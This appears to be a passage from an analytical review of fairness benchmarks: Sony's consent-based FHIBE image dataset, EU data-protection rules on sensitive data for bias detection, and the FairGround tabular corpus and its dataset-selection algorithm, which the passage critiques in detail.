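The labels also helped researchers investigate a contradiction between datasets. Models that detect whole people did slightly better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, an earlier fairness dataset. One model, Faster R-CNN, scored 0.92 for the darkest skin and 0.88 for the lightest in FHIBE, compared with 0.79 and 0.81 in FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that the model performed worse when part of the body was hidden. Among FHIBE photographs with most of the body visible, skin tone made no significant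 difference. That subset is smaller, so the test could have missed a small gap, but the result is a good reason not to draw conclusions about skin tone from either dataset alone.

Combinations of characteristics are harder to study. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of pronouns, age group, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine photographs or fewer. At about six photographs per person, these combinations often include only one or two people. The researchers compared only groups with at least ten people, which excludes most of the combinations.

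### Two models that link pictures and words

Xiang and colleagues also tested CLIP, which matches images to descriptions, and BLIP-2, which answers questions about them. CLIP chose a description without a gender, such as "a photo of a person", for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of people who use "she", which suggests that it treats men as the default. It was also more likely to link people of African or Asian ancestry with rural places. This result is harder to interpret because FHIBE has no label for rural or urban settings, and some of those pictures may actually show rural places.

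When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what a person had been convicted of, it gave "toxic" answers more often for people with darker skin and for people of African or Asian ancestry. They counted an answer as toxic if it contained a word from a list that includes "theft", "murder" and "crime". Almost any direct answer to the question would qualify, so the measure mainly shows how often BLIP-2 named a crime instead of declining to answer. A difference between groups is still worrying. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so developers would have to repeat the tests on current models to learn about them.

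### Easier pictures than the web's

People who send in photographs of themselves tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues measured each dataset's variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of completely different images that would be as varied as the dataset. FHIBE scored 70, well above Meta's collections (29 and 42) but below the three scraped or licensed datasets in the comparison (86, 94 and 151).

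FHIBE is therefore easy for models. Mask2Former, which outlines people in an image, scored at least 0.93 for both pronoun groups in FHIBE, compared with about 0.80 for men and women in COCO, a popular collection of web images. On locating joints, the models scored 0.98 or 0.99 for nearly every group in FHIBE. As with the folktables task on moving house, there is hardly any gap between groups to reduce, and a model that does badly on crowded streets could still pass the test.

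### What it cost, and who took part

Collecting FHIBE's photographs cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal advice and the data platform cost another $450,000. The total was about $74 per published photograph, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years. Collection alone cost about $30 per published photograph, and at that rate a dataset the size of CelebA, with about 200,000 photographs, would cost about $6 million to collect. Later projects could reuse Sony's forms and procedures, but they would still have to pay the participants.

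Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, and money came up at every stage. One curator doubted that any university or company would keep paying to maintain a dataset after its release. Others could not find people in remote regions, where they might first have to hand out smartphones. Sony funded the study, and several of its authors also worked on FHIBE, so it isn't independent evidence for Sony's approach. Most interviewees were from North America and Europe.

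FHIBE has the same difficulty reaching people. Its participants are crowd workers who know some English, own a suitable camera and don't mind strangers seeing their faces. They tend to be young. Only 484 of the labelled images show someone aged 60 or over, compared with 6,057 that show someone under 30. FHIBE corrects the usual shortage of photographs from Africa, but African crowd workers with smartphones may not be typical of the continent, and the people who most value their privacy are missing from every region. Requiring consent makes some selection unavoidable, but researchers could reduce it by recruiting in person and in more languages.

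### Sony as custodian

Sony AI owns FHIBE, writes the terms, chooses the replacement photographs and decides how long to keep the dataset online. The project's leader, Alice Xiang, is also the Sony Group's global head of AI governance (AIhub, *Interview with Alice Xiang*, 2025). Sony makes cameras, and FHIBE records the manufacturer of the camera that took each photograph, so the company controls a test that could compare its products with its competitors'. There is no sign that Sony has misused this position, but one curator interviewed by Zhao and colleagues objected in general to letting a few companies define what counts as fair.

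The arrangement also has advantages. Someone must answer withdrawal requests for as long as the photographs are public, which a research group may be unable to do if its funding ends after three years. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that they couldn't find out who was using their datasets, since a citation doesn't show whether a paper used the data or only the ideas. Sony has a list of users because everyone must register, but it can't see whether they delete old versions, so withdrawal depends on their honesty. An independent trust, funded in advance, could keep the same list without Sony's commercial interests.

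### Comparing scores after people withdraw

Every withdrawal changes the test slightly. Removing one person's six photographs makes almost no difference to an average over 10,318, but scores for small groups are more sensitive. The face verification test included only 11 people of Oceanian ancestry. Suppose a model succeeds on 72% of the photographs of a group that size, with the same number of photographs per person. If one person withdraws, and the model had succeeded on only 20% of that person's photographs, the group's score rises to 77% although the model is the same.

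A researcher with a new model can't test it on the old version of FHIBE, which all users had to delete. To compare it fairly with an older model, the researcher can run both on the current version. This is easy when the older model is public, but impossible if its owner has shut it down. Researchers could avoid this problem by saving each model's score for every photograph, along with the photograph's identification number. When someone withdraws, they would delete the scores for that person's photographs and compare the models on the photographs in both versions.

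Scraped datasets aren't stable either. Some curators store only links to images to avoid copyright claims, and the links break. Two researchers may then download different images for the same dataset, much as researchers used seven versions of Bank Marketing. Sony at least numbers FHIBE's versions and tells users about them.

### European law on sensitive data

Consent also has a legal role in Europe. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other matters, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Age and sex are not on the list, though the rest of the GDPR applies to them. Exceptions to the ban include explicit consent and a substantial public interest that European or national law recognises.

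The EU's AI Act used the second exception. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This covered a company that developed a credit-scoring model, but not a bank that only used it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The new article widens the permission to cover the bank as well as the developer, and to include AI systems and models that aren't high-risk. For these additional users, the possible bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The article doesn't oblige them to look for such bias.

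The conditions are as strict as before. An earlier proposal would have relaxed them, but in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes how the political agreement restored that standard. Anyone relying on Article 4a must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
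- limit the reuse of the data, and apply the best available security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from all other parties;
- delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first;
- record why the processing was strictly necessary.

These rules suit a private audit, but they are harder to reconcile with separate cut-offs for each ethnic group, because the bank would have to keep collecting applicants' ethnicity indefinitely. They also rule out a shared benchmark, because the holder may not pass the data on. A European team that wants to publish photographs labelled with people's ethnic origin therefore needs another legal basis, most obviously explicit consent. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw that consent at any time, so the benchmark would need a withdrawal procedure like Sony's.

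The first condition could also make public benchmarks more important, because the developer of a face detector may have to explain why FHIBE isn't sufficient before collecting its own sensitive data. A bank would find it easier to explain why it needs its own data, because no public dataset contains its applicants, and synthetic records may not rank methods in the same order as real ones.

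## FairGround: choosing datasets by a stated rule

Few researchers can pay for a new dataset as Sony did, so most will keep choosing among existing ones. In October 2025, Simson and colleagues released FairGround, a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with a Python package that prepares them and an algorithm that selects a subset by a published rule. A fixed selection makes cherry-picking harder, because there are 13,244 ways to choose three of the 44 datasets and a new method will look good on some of those combinations by luck.

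### A forerunner with 20 datasets

Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, had already published Python functions for fetching 20 datasets, at a time when AIF360 offered eight. Each function also specifies which outcome is favourable and which group is privileged. They changed the data as little as possible because data preparation affects fairness and is hard to undo. They hoped that future papers would use at least 20 datasets.

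The suite carries over some old problems. The paper's example note, for German Credit, defines the privileged group as all the men in the column for sex and marital status. Grömping had shown four years earlier that some people's sex can't be determined from this column.

Hirzel and Feffer also trained boosted trees on all 20 datasets and reached 100% balanced accuracy on a couple of them. One explanation is that the inputs contain the answer, as in Ricci, where the exam score determines every promotion. Hirzel and Feffer call the result overfitting, but that is less likely because they used cross-validation, which tests a model on records it hasn't trained on.

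### Forty-four datasets from 22 sources

Simson and colleagues began with 37 datasets from the survey by Fabris and colleagues and added the folktables tasks. They left out 11 datasets that weren't freely available and 18 that didn't suit the task or that nobody could reconstruct, and they recorded their reasons for those 18. A dataset of cancer cases had state totals instead of individual records. A dataset of football players had no clear sensitive attribute, though an earlier paper had created one by guessing nationalities from names. They also excluded four extra versions of COMPAS, three of them because it was unclear how they differed from ProPublica's files.

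A name such as Bank Marketing can refer to several files, so FairGround counts each version as a separate dataset. Its 44 datasets come from 22 sources. Ten are from the American Community Survey (the five folktables tasks, each in a full and a small version), four each are from Bank Marketing and German Credit, and three each are from COMPAS and the medical survey MEPS. An average over all 44 gives the American Community Survey ten times as much weight as Adult, which appears once.

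Even the two suites disagree about how many records a dataset has:

| Dataset | Hirzel and Feffer | FairGround |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 32,560 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4,020 | 4,743 |
| Law School | 20,800 | 22,407 or 18,692 |
| MEPS, panel 21 | 17,052 | 15,675 |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 1,993 |

For Adult, FairGround evidently uses only the original training set. The missing record in the last row may be due to a software error that treated the first record as column names. One record hardly matters, but the larger differences mean that results on "Law School" from the two suites aren't comparable.

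FairGround also includes some datasets that its builders don't recommend. According to the package's documentation, *FairML Datasets*, datasets with known faults carry a warning and are included mainly for comparison with earlier work.

### What FairGround records about each dataset

Each dataset comes with 35 facts that people entered by hand and 27 that the package calculates. The hand-entered facts include the country, the years covered, the licence, the usual target and which outcome is good for the person concerned. The calculated facts include the amount of missing data, the size of each group and each group's rate of favourable outcomes.

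The most useful calculated figure is probably the "sensitive AUC". The package trains a random forest to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns and measures how well it does. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, while a value near 1 means a model can predict people's groups even after a researcher deletes the group column.

Another figure, the Gini-Simpson index, works for one of its two purposes but not for the other:

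```
index = 1 − p₁² − p₂²
```

If p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population, the index is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. For the lender's groups of 600 and 400, it is 0.48. But Simson and colleagues also apply the formula to the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. If both groups have a rate of 0.5, the index is 0.5, and if both have a rate of 0.1, it is 0.98. The two groups have equal rates in both cases, so the index mostly reflects how rare favourable outcomes are.

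Users can change most steps of the data preparation and export the data after any step. By default, the package fills in missing values, which keeps people with incomplete records in the data. It can also convert all the data to numbers and limit it to two outcomes and two groups, for methods that require this format.

### Seven methods on 136 scenarios

Simson and colleagues used this reduced form to test how much the choice of dataset affects a comparison. They tried each sensitive attribute alone and, for datasets with fewer than four, also in combination, which gave 136 scenarios. They ran seven fairness-aware methods and an ordinary logistic regression on each scenario with five seeds, for a total of 5,440 models.

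The seven methods came from AIF360, the open-source toolkit introduced in *AI Fairness 360* (2018). Two were pre-processing methods: learning fair representations (LFR) and the disparate impact remover, the column-adjusting method that Friedler and colleagues had tested. Four were in-training methods: adversarial debiasing, grid search, GerryFair (designed to protect many overlapping subgroups), and a "meta-algorithm" that lets the user choose among fairness constraints. The last was a post-processing method.

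For each model, they calculated the change from the ordinary model:

```
change = score with the method − score of the ordinary model
```

If a method reduces a gap from 0.20 to 0.15, the change is −0.05. This change was calculated for balanced accuracy, F1 score, equalized odds difference and demographic parity difference.

Many of the changes were 0.01 or less in either direction. Simson and colleagues interpret these as cases where the methods were ineffective. Some may instead be cases where the ordinary model had almost no gap to reduce, a problem Han and colleagues screened their datasets for. Where the changes were larger, fairer models were usually less accurate.

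No method ranked first in every scenario. LFR, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied widely between scenarios. LFR sometimes failed, either because its training didn't converge or because it produced data with only one outcome. Other runs exceeded the time limit. If a method fails mainly on difficult datasets, its average rank over the remaining ones makes it look better than it is.

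A more general weakness of the ranking is that nobody tuned the methods. Eight models, 136 scenarios and five seeds account for all 5,440 runs, so each method had only one setting per scenario. A stronger or weaker setting could have changed its rank. The in-training methods also don't all use logistic regression as their base model, so part of their measured change may come from the different model. The data had only two groups, so the comparison couldn't test GerryFair's main advantage. Simson and colleagues rightly present the results as an illustration of what the corpus can do, not as a definitive ranking.

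They also trained random forests to predict from the recorded facts how well each method would work in a scenario. The sensitive AUC was important for every method. For adversarial debiasing, the shares of binary and integer columns mattered more. This may reflect a real property of the method, but the forest could also be using these shares to identify the source. The ten datasets from the American Community Survey have similar columns, so a forest trained on a method's results for some of them can predict its results on the others. A stricter test would hold out every version of a source at once.

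### Which methods ever come first

If researchers had used only Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven methods would never have come first. Simson and colleagues compare this with other collections, including two that their algorithm selected from permissively licensed datasets:

| Collection | Datasets | Never first on equalized odds | Never first on demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
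| Adult, COMPAS, German Credit | 3 | Disparate impact remover, GerryFair, post-processing | The same three |
| Friedler and colleagues | 5 | GerryFair, post-processing | The same two |
| AIF360 | 7 | Disparate impact remover, post-processing | Post-processing |
| ABCFair | 5 | LFR | LFR |
| FairGround, small | 5 | Meta-algorithm | None |
| FairGround, larger | 16 | None | None |

The table shows that a small collection can hide a method's successes, but it is weak evidence for the selection algorithm. More datasets give every method more chances to win, so the larger FairGround collection would probably do well however its builders chose it. Among the collections of five, ABCFair's does almost as well as FairGround's. The comparison is also biased toward FairGround, because the algorithm selected datasets on which these seven methods behaved differently, and the table uses the same seven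 methods to evaluate that selection. A better test would add an eighth method or compare FairGround's five datasets with many random sets of five.

"First" here means having the smallest gap, regardless of accuracy. Whenever a method gives everyone the same answer, it has no gap, so it comes first or ties for first.

In the paper's table, the disparate impact remover comes first on demographic parity for none of the 44 datasets in the full set, but for at least one of the 32 with permissive licences, all of which are among the 44. Either this is a misprint or the two columns use different sensitive attributes for the same datasets. If the attributes differ, changing them was enough to change which method came first.

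### A formula and a name

Two other inconsistencies affect what the results mean. The first is in the formula that Simson and colleagues print for the equalized odds difference:

```
largest true positive rate − smallest true positive rate
```

This formula is the equal opportunity difference, because it leaves out false positives. The appendix to the Bank Marketing study has the same formula, so the error may be in the software or only in text the authors reused.

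The paper's description of its post-processing method also doesn't match the method's label. The text describes the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues, but the label in the tables and figures, and in the thesis where Simson reprints the paper, is "CalibratedEqOdds". That method keeps the scores calibrated and equalises one chosen kind of error by replacing some people's scores with their group's average. The labels for the other six methods match the names in AIF360, so this one probably does too. If so, the paper tested the calibrated method, and the absence of post-processing from the winners on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit doesn't conflict with Cruz and Hardt, who tested group-specific cut-offs.

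Checking the public analysis code should answer both questions. Until someone does, it is safest to treat the equalized odds results as equal opportunity results and to draw no conclusion about separate cut-offs.

### The selection algorithm

Running every method on all 136 scenarios takes time, so Simson and colleagues wanted smaller collections that would still show how differently methods can behave. Their algorithm compares two scenarios, a and b, using Spearman's rank correlation, r_ab, between the changes in the methods' scores. If the same methods improve and worsen in both scenarios, the second adds little to the first.

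The algorithm starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others. With M scenarios in total, the average for scenario a is

```
average(a) = sum of r_ab over all other scenarios b / (M − 1)
```

It then adds scenarios one at a time. For each remaining scenario j, it calculates the average correlation with the collection C chosen so far:

```
average(j, C) = sum of r_ij over all i in C / number of scenarios in C
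```

The scenario with the lowest value joins the collection, and all other scenarios from the same dataset drop out. The process stops when the collection reaches a chosen size, k, or when no remaining scenario has an average below a chosen limit, τ.

For example, four scenarios from different datasets, A, B, C and D, might have correlations of 0.8 between A and B, 0.1 between A and C, 0.3 between A and D, 0.2 between B and C, 0.4 between B and D, and −0.3 between C and D.

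| Scenario | Average with the other three | Correlation with C | Average with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.00 | – | – |
| D | 0.13 | −0.3 | – |

The algorithm picks C first because it has the lowest average, then D, with −0.3. If the limit is 0, the algorithm stops there because A and B both have positive averages. If a researcher wants three scenarios and sets no limit, the algorithm also adds A. Leaving out B is sensible because A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and are nearly interchangeable.

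With k = 5, the algorithm chose ACSPublicCoverage grouped by race; Heart Disease by sex; American mortgage applications by sex and race; New York police stops by sex, race and age; and the small version of ACSEmployment by race. With a limit of 0, it chose 22 scenarios from only 12 sources, because the rule treats versions of a dataset as different datasets. Three of the 22 use COMPAS and three use German Credit, datasets that earlier critics wanted to retire.

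### Informative or merely random?

Simson and colleagues assume that scenarios on which methods behave differently make more informative benchmarks, which is only half right. A high correlation with other scenarios shows that a scenario is redundant. A low correlation may mean that the scenario reveals a strength or weakness the others miss, but it may also mean that the methods have no real effect there, so their order is random and doesn't correlate with their order on other scenarios.

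The algorithm doesn't distinguish between these cases, and its first step favours the random one. Suppose methods have real effects in three scenarios, and each pair of these scenarios has a correlation of 0.5. In a fourth scenario, no method has any effect, so its correlations with the other three are about 0. The average correlation with the other scenarios is then about 0.33 for each of the first three and about 0 for the fourth. Because the algorithm starts with the lowest average, it picks the fourth scenario first, even though it is the only one that can't be used to compare methods.

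Chance can also produce strongly negative correlations, so they don't prove that the scenarios are informative. Seven methods and four measures give 28 changes per scenario. The rank correlation of two unrelated lists of 28 independent numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√27, or 0.19. Among more than 100 candidates for second place, the lowest correlation would typically be around −0.5 by chance.

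An average correlation below zero also means little for a large collection. If all the runs are complete, the average among n scenarios can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.05 for 22 scenarios. The average for the 22 scenarios FairGround selected must therefore be between −0.05 and 0, and random rankings would give an average close to that range.

ACSPublicCoverage by race comes first in all three published lists, which gives some reason for concern because the gap between groups may be small. Han and colleagues, who also merged race into two groups, found a demographic parity difference of only 0.5 percentage points on that task. Their data covered fewer people and their base model was a neural network, so the gap may be larger in FairGround. With more than a million records, the order of the methods may also be repeatable. But ranks don't reflect the size of differences, so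 a method that changes the gap by 0.001 can rank above another as clearly as one that changes it by 0.1.

Heart Disease by sex, which comes second in all three lists, has 303 records, so a 30% test set contains 91 patients. If 20 patients of one sex in the test set have the favourable outcome, changing the prediction for one of them moves that group's true positive rate by five percentage points, so much of the difference between methods on this dataset could be noise.

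Simson and colleagues could use their existing runs to check how serious the problem is. They have five seeds for every scenario, so they could rank the methods separately for each seed and calculate the correlation between those rankings. In a good benchmark scenario, the rankings would correlate strongly across seeds and weakly with rankings from other scenarios. They could also compare near-duplicates. The 22 scenarios include two versions of German Credit with the same 1,000 borrowers, both grouped by age. If the methods rank very differently on those two, the cause is data preparation or chance, since the people are the same.

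A diverse collection also isn't necessarily relevant to a particular use. The small collection with permissive licences consists of ACSPublicCoverage, Heart Disease, Bank Marketing, a set of 2,000 invented job applicants, and Communities and Crime. Each record in Communities and Crime describes a community instead of a person, so the groups being compared are places with more or fewer residents aged 12 to 21. A lender would learn more by using the facts FairGround records to find finance datasets with a gap between groups like its own.

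Some researchers could use the whole corpus instead of selecting datasets. The first pass of the experiment took 11 hours on a machine with 76 processor cores, or about 100 core-hours for each of the eight models. Many university groups have enough computing power to do that for one new method. A proper search over 50 settings would take about 5,000 core-hours. A small collection is most useful for this kind of tuning, before a final test on the whole corpus.

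### Licences and the right to pass data on

Of the 44 datasets, 32 have licences that let anyone share and adapt them, sometimes with conditions. Simson and colleagues publish prepared copies of these. Users have to get the other 12 from the source. These include the police stop data, which New York publishes with all rights reserved, and the three COMPAS files, for which no licence could be found.

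The Hirzel and Feffer suite contains no data either. Its functions download 15 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and print instructions for manually downloading the other five, which come from ProPublica and MEPS. Both projects leave users responsible for following the datasets' licences, but FairGround lists the licences in one place. Its terms of use also forbid any attempt to identify the people in the data.

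A listed licence is valid only if whoever granted it had the right to do so. FairGround lists Adult, German Credit and Heart Disease under the same Creative Commons licence, version 4.0. That version was released in 2013, but the datasets date from 1996, 1994 and 1988, so somebody must have added the licence later. One version of German Credit has a different licence, the Apache licence for software, although it describes the same borrowers. FairGround lists the folktables data as free of all restrictions, but Ding and colleagues had provided only scripts, citing restrictions on redistribution. A careful builder would check the Census Bureau's terms before relying on either account.

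Downloading from the source also makes results harder to reproduce. Simson and colleagues archive each release of their package, which preserves the code but not the 12 datasets they can't copy. They could publish a checksum for each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A user whose download gave a different checksum would know the file had changed, and publishing checksums wouldn't infringe anyone's rights.

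### A mostly American corpus

Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of FairGround's 44 datasets come from the United States. Their table of countries adds up to 47 datasets, but their list of datasets supports the claim, since 25 of the 44 (57%) are entirely American. Six are from Portugal and four from Germany, but these ten come from only three sources: Bank Marketing, German Credit and a file of data on school students. No dataset is specifically from Africa or South America.

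To reduce this imbalance, Simson and colleagues used the algorithm to build collections with no two datasets from the same country. The largest has ten datasets, but they don't represent ten countries. One is artificial and has no country, and another, on drug use, has respondents from around the world. Heart Disease is listed under "Hungary, Switzerland and the United States", which the rule treats as separate from the United States. Its records may all come from Cleveland, Ohio, because it has 303 of them, the same number as the part of the dataset collected there. Simson and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is still not diverse enough and call for new data.

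### The search for a European alternative

A selection rule can only choose from datasets that exist. Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a European replacement for Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They wanted a publicly available tabular dataset, no more than 25 years old, about people in Europe, with an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person.

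A search of a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets found 22 with suitable data and tasks, although the breakdown by region adds up to 23. Fourteen were American and three were European. Of the European datasets, one was too old and another, the Dutch census of 2001, requires approval from its distributor. That left Student Performance, a dataset of records from two Portuguese high schools that Lenders and Calders later extended.

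To compare it with Adult and COMPAS, Legast and colleagues trained models with the meta-algorithm, one of the methods in FairGround's experiment, at strengths from 0 (no fairness constraint) to 1 (equal rates of positive predictions). On Adult, stronger constraints generally reduced the gaps. On COMPAS, increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.7 widened them, and only settings above 0.7 reduced them, with a marked loss of accuracy. In a comparison with one setting per dataset, like FairGround's, the method could therefore appear to help or harm on COMPAS, depending on the setting chosen.

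On Student Performance, the ordinary model already treated boys and girls almost equally by two of the three group measures, and no constrained model did better on those two. The method reduced a clear gap between students under 18 and older ones. But older students have often repeated a year, and past failure is reasonable to use when predicting exam results. Legast and colleagues therefore question whether age should count as a sensitive attribute there.

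So the only dataset that met their criteria has little unfairness by sex to correct, and its unfairness by age is questionable. They recommend looking beyond open-access data. For Europe, the Dutch census is an obvious place to start, but researchers must apply for access and wait for a decision, so a program that loops through 44 datasets can't fetch it automatically.
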